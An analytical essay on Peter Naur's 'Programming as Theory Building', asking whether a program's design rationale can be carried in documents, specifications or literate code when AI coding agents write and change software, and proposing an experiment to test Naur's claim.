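According to Naur, a programmer who has the theory of a program can explain how each part relates to the outside world, justify why each part is the way it is, and respond well to requests for changes. The website with the 30-minute idle limit illustrates all three. While a visitor types, the page sends the server a short request once a minute. A programmer with the theory knows that the limit exists because visitors share computers, and that the requests exist because the server can't detect typing. If the owner adds training videos and decides that watching one counts as activity, this programmer sees that a viewer, like someone typing, is present but not clicking, and has the video player send the same request. Another programmer might switch the limit off on video pages. That also keeps the viewer signed in, but it adds an exception that every later change to the limit has to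 allow for.

### The compiler that a second team extended

Naur's main evidence is a story about a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Group A had written a good one, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group A gave them the annotated code, a lot of written design discussion and personal advice.

Group B showed its design ideas to group A before building them. In several major cases, the ideas didn't use facilities that the compiler already had and that the documentation discussed at length. Group B instead proposed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's "power and simplicity". Group A spotted the problems instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure.

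Group B got the compiler it wanted, which shows the value of group A's advice. The compiler's structure decayed later, after other programmers in group B's organization took over without group A's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but additions of many kinds had made it useless.

Naur also described a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring factories. The programmers who installed it and diagnosed its faults had worked with it for years, and relied almost entirely on their own knowledge and the annotated code. Programmers at the customers' sites had the documentation and full guidance, but regularly ran into problems that the first group could easily solve.

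Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. A dead program may still run and produce useful results, and its death becomes apparent only when nobody can respond intelligently to a request for a change. To keep a program alive, new programmers have to work closely with those who already understand it, much as music students learn by playing under a teacher's guidance. Naur called it "strictly impossible" to recover the theory from documentation alone. He advised a new team to discard the old code and solve the problem from scratch.

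### Where the argument is weakest

The argument can be set out like this:

1. People will keep asking for changes to a program, including changes that nobody foresaw.
2. To make such a change well, a programmer has to see what in the existing program it resembles.
3. No set of rules or criteria can define that resemblance.
4. So no document can give a reader the ability to see it.
5. So a program stays in good condition only while people who have this ability look after it, or teach their successors in person.

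The weakest step in the argument is the inference that no document can hold this knowledge because no rules can express it. A document can contain examples as well as rules. Physics students learn to treat a pendulum as a case of Newton's laws partly by working through textbook problems. Naur wrote that a programmer's theory depends largely on familiarity with model solutions to typical problems, and people can learn those from a book. Machine learning gives another reason for doubt, since programs have learned to recognize faces from examples even though nobody can write down what makes two photographs show the same face.

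The compiler story doesn't fill this gap because, as Dominic Fox points out in *Holding A Theory*, on the blog codepoetics, the knowledge group B needed was in the documentation. He infers that the problem was salience, meaning that group B had the same information as group A but didn't know which parts mattered. On this reading, better documents might have helped, for example by directing a newcomer to the right facility.

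Naur could fairly reply that knowing what matters for a given change is what he meant by the theory. The sentence "Anything that counts as activity should use the once-a-minute request" would have prevented the exception for videos, but to write it, the website's team would have needed to expect that somebody would add another kind of activity. Using AI to make documentation easier to write doesn't solve this problem. Rocha (2025) raised that idea and rejected it as a misreading, because Naur's objection was not about how much work documentation takes.

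This reply supports a weaker conclusion than Naur's. A document can't list the relevant facility for every future change, but a capable reader may still work it out from the code, the reasons and some past examples. Whether readers can do this needs to be tested by experiment, and two stories from experience are not enough to support the claim "strictly impossible".

### Who has the theory when an agent writes the code?

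In every session, a coding agent is somewhat like group B in Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building", the team that had to extend a compiler written by group A. Group B could ask group A for advice, but the agent may have no original programmer to ask. People disagree about what this implies for the "theory", Naur's term for the understanding of a program that its programmers hold.

Some think this knowledge stays with the human. Burke (2026) explains in *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* that, on Naur's view, the programmer has to build and carry the whole theory of the program, because the model's weights don't change while they work together. Dave (2025), in *Go read Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building" and then come back*, goes further and uses Naur to argue against the idea that language models can do programmers' work, since they have "no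 'theory'". The fixed weights are a weak reason to think the knowledge stays with the human, because they rule out only lasting memory. An agent could still form an understanding within a session, held in the text it has read and written, and then lose it.

The engineer Sean Goedecke holds roughly this view. In *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, he agrees with Naur that the theory is the main product of engineering work. According to a summary on daily.dev, he sees evidence that agents can build theories too, at least of small areas and common patterns, but they have to start from scratch every session. He also says that only about 10% of what agents produce reaches production, because developers use their own theory to reject the rest.

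Monperrus (2026), in *Knowledge as Code*, takes the position furthest from Naur's. He argues that because agents remember nothing between sessions, the theory has to exist outside anyone's mind, mainly in the code. A machine can also run and test code, which it can't do with a theory in someone's head.

He supports this with recordings of his own agents' work over eight months. In at least 11.6% of 24,957 edits to code or data files, the agent used a name or number it had first seen by running something. In one case, an agent created a channel in the messaging app Telegram, looked at the response, and wrote code to read responses of that form. Evidently, agents can learn some facts about a system's behavior by experimenting, without any document. But they can't learn this way why the owner chose 30 minutes. Monperrus concedes that nobody can execute goals, values or the reasons for a choice.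 He would put them in comments, which no test checks. Testing is also less common than his argument needs. Of the 41 repositories his agents had written entirely on their own, 33 had no test suite.

It's also possible that nobody has the theory. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes a student team that was building a product quickly with AI. By week eight, simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey talked to them, none could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together, and they hadn't written the reasons down either.

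Programmers use "technical debt" for shortcuts in code that make later changes harder. Storey adds "cognitive debt", the loss of a team's shared understanding, and "intent debt", the lack of written goals, constraints and reasons. Cognitive and intent debt can make each other worse, because new team members can't learn a system's purpose from documents that omit it, and people who don't know the purpose can't write it down. Cognitive debt is also easy to miss because it tends to appear without failing builds, as what Storey calls "a silent loss of shared theory".

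Her explanation for why AI speeds this up is plausible. Someone who writes code by hand, even badly, learns something about how it works, while someone who accepts an agent's code may not. But the student team is one anecdote, and inexperienced teams also lost track of their designs before AI. Storey says that incomplete understanding is an old problem that now develops faster.

Storey builds on Naur but has more faith in documents. She thinks a team without records of its intent can't repair its understanding, and that it's best to record reasons when making a decision because they may be impossible to recover later. But she also warns that AI-written documentation can make a team look as though it understands a system when it doesn't. Her remedies therefore include having developers explain code they didn't write and having an agent build a feature a second time so that people can learn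 from the process. In *The Intent Debt*, Osmani (2026) calls intent debt the one kind of debt that agents can't reduce for their users.

Not everyone agrees that there is a problem. Storey reports that some practitioners don't think it matters how a system came to be, because a team can reconstruct what it needs. Others compare agents to employees, whose managers have always had to trust work they don't understand in detail.

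### Documentation written as if the design had been rational

A year after Naur's paper, Parnas and Clements made the best-known case for documents in *A Rational Design Process*. They thought software design is disorderly, since designers learn important details only while building and sometimes have to backtrack. They advised designers to "fake it" by writing the documents that a perfectly rational team would have written.

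The team writes the requirements first, then the design, and refers to both while building. It notes any missing fact where that fact belongs. If someone finds a mistake in a document, they correct it there and in every later document that depends on it, so that the corrected version looks like the original plan. Parnas and Clements compare this to mathematics, where people publish polished proofs because readers want to understand the theorem rather than relive its discovery.

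The one thing the team doesn't tidy away is its record of rejected alternatives. An invented entry for the website:

```
Rejected: no idle limit on pages with videos.
Why we considered it: visitors were signed out while watching.
Why we rejected it: every later change to the limit would need
a special case. The video player reports activity instead.
```

This is the kind of justification that Naur thought programmers carry in their heads. A reader can use it without tracing it back to its foundations, even if, as Naur would reply, it always ends in somebody's intuition (here, that special cases are worth avoiding). An agent asked to add live chat could read this entry and have the chat window report activity too. Many agent-written records omit such reasons, so a team would have to ask for them.

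Parnas and Clements claimed that with documents like these, new programmers "do not have to depend completely on the old staff". Their evidence is a requirements document for the software of the A-7E military aircraft. Years after the document was completed, the organization that tested the software still used it to choose tests, and people used it to describe what each change could and couldn't affect. This is good evidence that a document can stay useful to people other than its writers. It's weaker evidence against Naur, because choosing tests takes less insight into a design than deciding how to extend it, and some of the original staff may still have been available.

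They also noticed a problem that supports Naur's view. People who write documentation near the end of a project tend to take the major decisions for granted, so they record small details they might forget. Their documentation helps readers who already know the system but is "impenetrable for newcomers".

### Putting the explanation next to the code

If group B's problem was finding the relevant passage, it may help to put the explanation where the reader will be looking. In 1984 the computer scientist Donald Knuth proposed something like this, called literate programming. A programmer writes an essay with the code inside it, and concentrates on "explaining to human beings what we want a computer to do". Burke, following Fox, treats this as a rival to Naur's view because it assumes that good prose can convey a program's theory.

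Burke built notlob, a version for people and agents. Each file contains the explanation, the code and the tests, so an agent that opens the file to change the code gets the reasons too. Programs also map which headings, functions and tests refer to each other. Burke recommends using the prose for what the code can't show, such as the motivation for a feature or a constraint on the design.

Burke hasn't tested notlob in a controlled experiment, and his own projects show some of its limits. Claude Code often searched for a word and read only a few lines around it, which defeats the purpose of having the explanation nearby. In a game based on Petri nets, a kind of mathematical diagram, the prose stated formal properties essential to the game, but no agent wrote tests for them. A document can also pass on a mistaken theory just as well as a correct one. In a project to date a poem attributed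 to Sappho, the agent copied the human author's misspelled proper names and an unexamined assumption about the direction of a mountain.

### An agent rebuilt from 926 words

The boldest claim for documents comes from an experiment in which a coding agent built another coding agent. In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) had a language model write a 926-word specification for a simple coding agent, covering its commands, error handling and loop of calling tools and reading the results. He gave the specification to Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, with the instruction "implement the spec in a single python file". The program worked without manual edits. When he gave it the same specification and instruction, it wrote another working agent. He checked both programs against the specification by hand.

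Monperrus concludes that the specification is the lasting product and that a team can regenerate the code whenever it likes. He suggests reviewing specifications instead of code, and treating the code as a by-product that needn't be kept under version control.

The experiment does show that a short text can be enough to get a working program, with nobody to explain it. But it is weak evidence on whether the text contained the program's theory, because the model probably knew most of what it needed before it read the specification. The program was a coding agent, and several of those are open source and people have written a lot about how they work. A model had also written the specification, so the text may have contained very little that another model couldn't have supplied.

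Giving Claude Code only the sentence "Write a simple coding agent in Python" would help show how much the specification contributed. If that program also worked, the 926 words would mostly have settled details such as command names. Monperrus doesn't report this comparison, but does report that smaller and older models failed with the same kind of specification, so success depended on the model's ability as well as the document. The second build is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because the generated program is a loop that calls a language model, and the model does the hard part.

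Less familiar software seems to need more text. Monperrus mentions Attractor, a project published only as a specification, which is about 38 times as long as his. In the *SpecFirst* experiment, agents worked from specifications of many different programs, and even with the best model they failed about a third of the hidden tests. For a company's private system, the specification would also have to include facts no model could guess, such as the website's shared computers.

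Monperrus suggests finding what a specification leaves out by having two models implement it independently and comparing how the programs behave. This would catch many ambiguities, but two models with similar training may fill a gap with the same guess. The test would then miss the gap, which would go unnoticed until a user objected to the guess.

The experiment doesn't contradict Naur's advice, either. He told new teams to discard the old code and solve the problem afresh, which is close to what the agents did. His reason was that building a theory to fit existing code is difficult and slow, and agents have since made rewriting easy. But his argument was about changing a program that people already use, and Monperrus didn't ask either agent to do that. Regenerating the website's code after each change could also alter any choice the specification leaves out, as Böckeler saw when Tessl produced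 different code from the same specification.

Monperrus cites a larger example, in which a team at OpenAI used Codex to write about a million lines of code in five months, with none written by hand, and treated its documents as the reference. But three to seven engineers worked on the project throughout, so the people who might have had the theory were still there.

### What would count against Naur?

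Naur's claim is hard to test because almost any result can be made to fit it. If a new team succeeds, one can say that it already knew something about the original team's theory or that it built a different theory of its own, and Naur allowed for both. Testing the claim requires a prediction about the work, and the clearest is that changes by people who have only the files will gradually damage the program's structure.

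An experiment could start with a private program that has an unusual design and can't have been in a model's training data. The original team documents it as Parnas and Clements advise. Once the documents are finished, somebody outside the team invents a series of 20 changes, so nobody can write the documents to fit them. One group of agents makes the changes with only the code, another with the code and the documents, and a third with both and the chance to question the original team. The original team also makes the same changes. Its members then judge all the versions without knowing who made which, and mark where each change uses the existing structure and where it works around that structure.

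If the agents with documents did as well as the original team, and their twentieth change was no harder than their first, that would be strong evidence against Naur. Comparing them with the group that had only the code would show how much the documents contributed. The series of changes has to be long because the damage in Naur's example took years to build up and wouldn't be visible in a single change that passes its tests.

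If the agents failed, that wouldn't prove him right, since the documents might have been bad or the agents weak. To help distinguish these explanations, the researchers could write down everything the original team told the third group and give it to new agents as a file. Suppose the new agents handled the changes discussed in the file but damaged the program's structure when they made other changes, while agents that could still ask questions didn't. Then the original team would know something that its written answers had failed to pass on. If the new agents did just as well on the other changes as the agents that could ask questions, the missing knowledge could be written down but hadn't been.

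Naur complained in 1985 that nobody had tested programming methods in properly controlled experiments, partly because of the cost. This experiment would take years with human teams. Agents could do their share in days, and most of the cost would be the original team's time.
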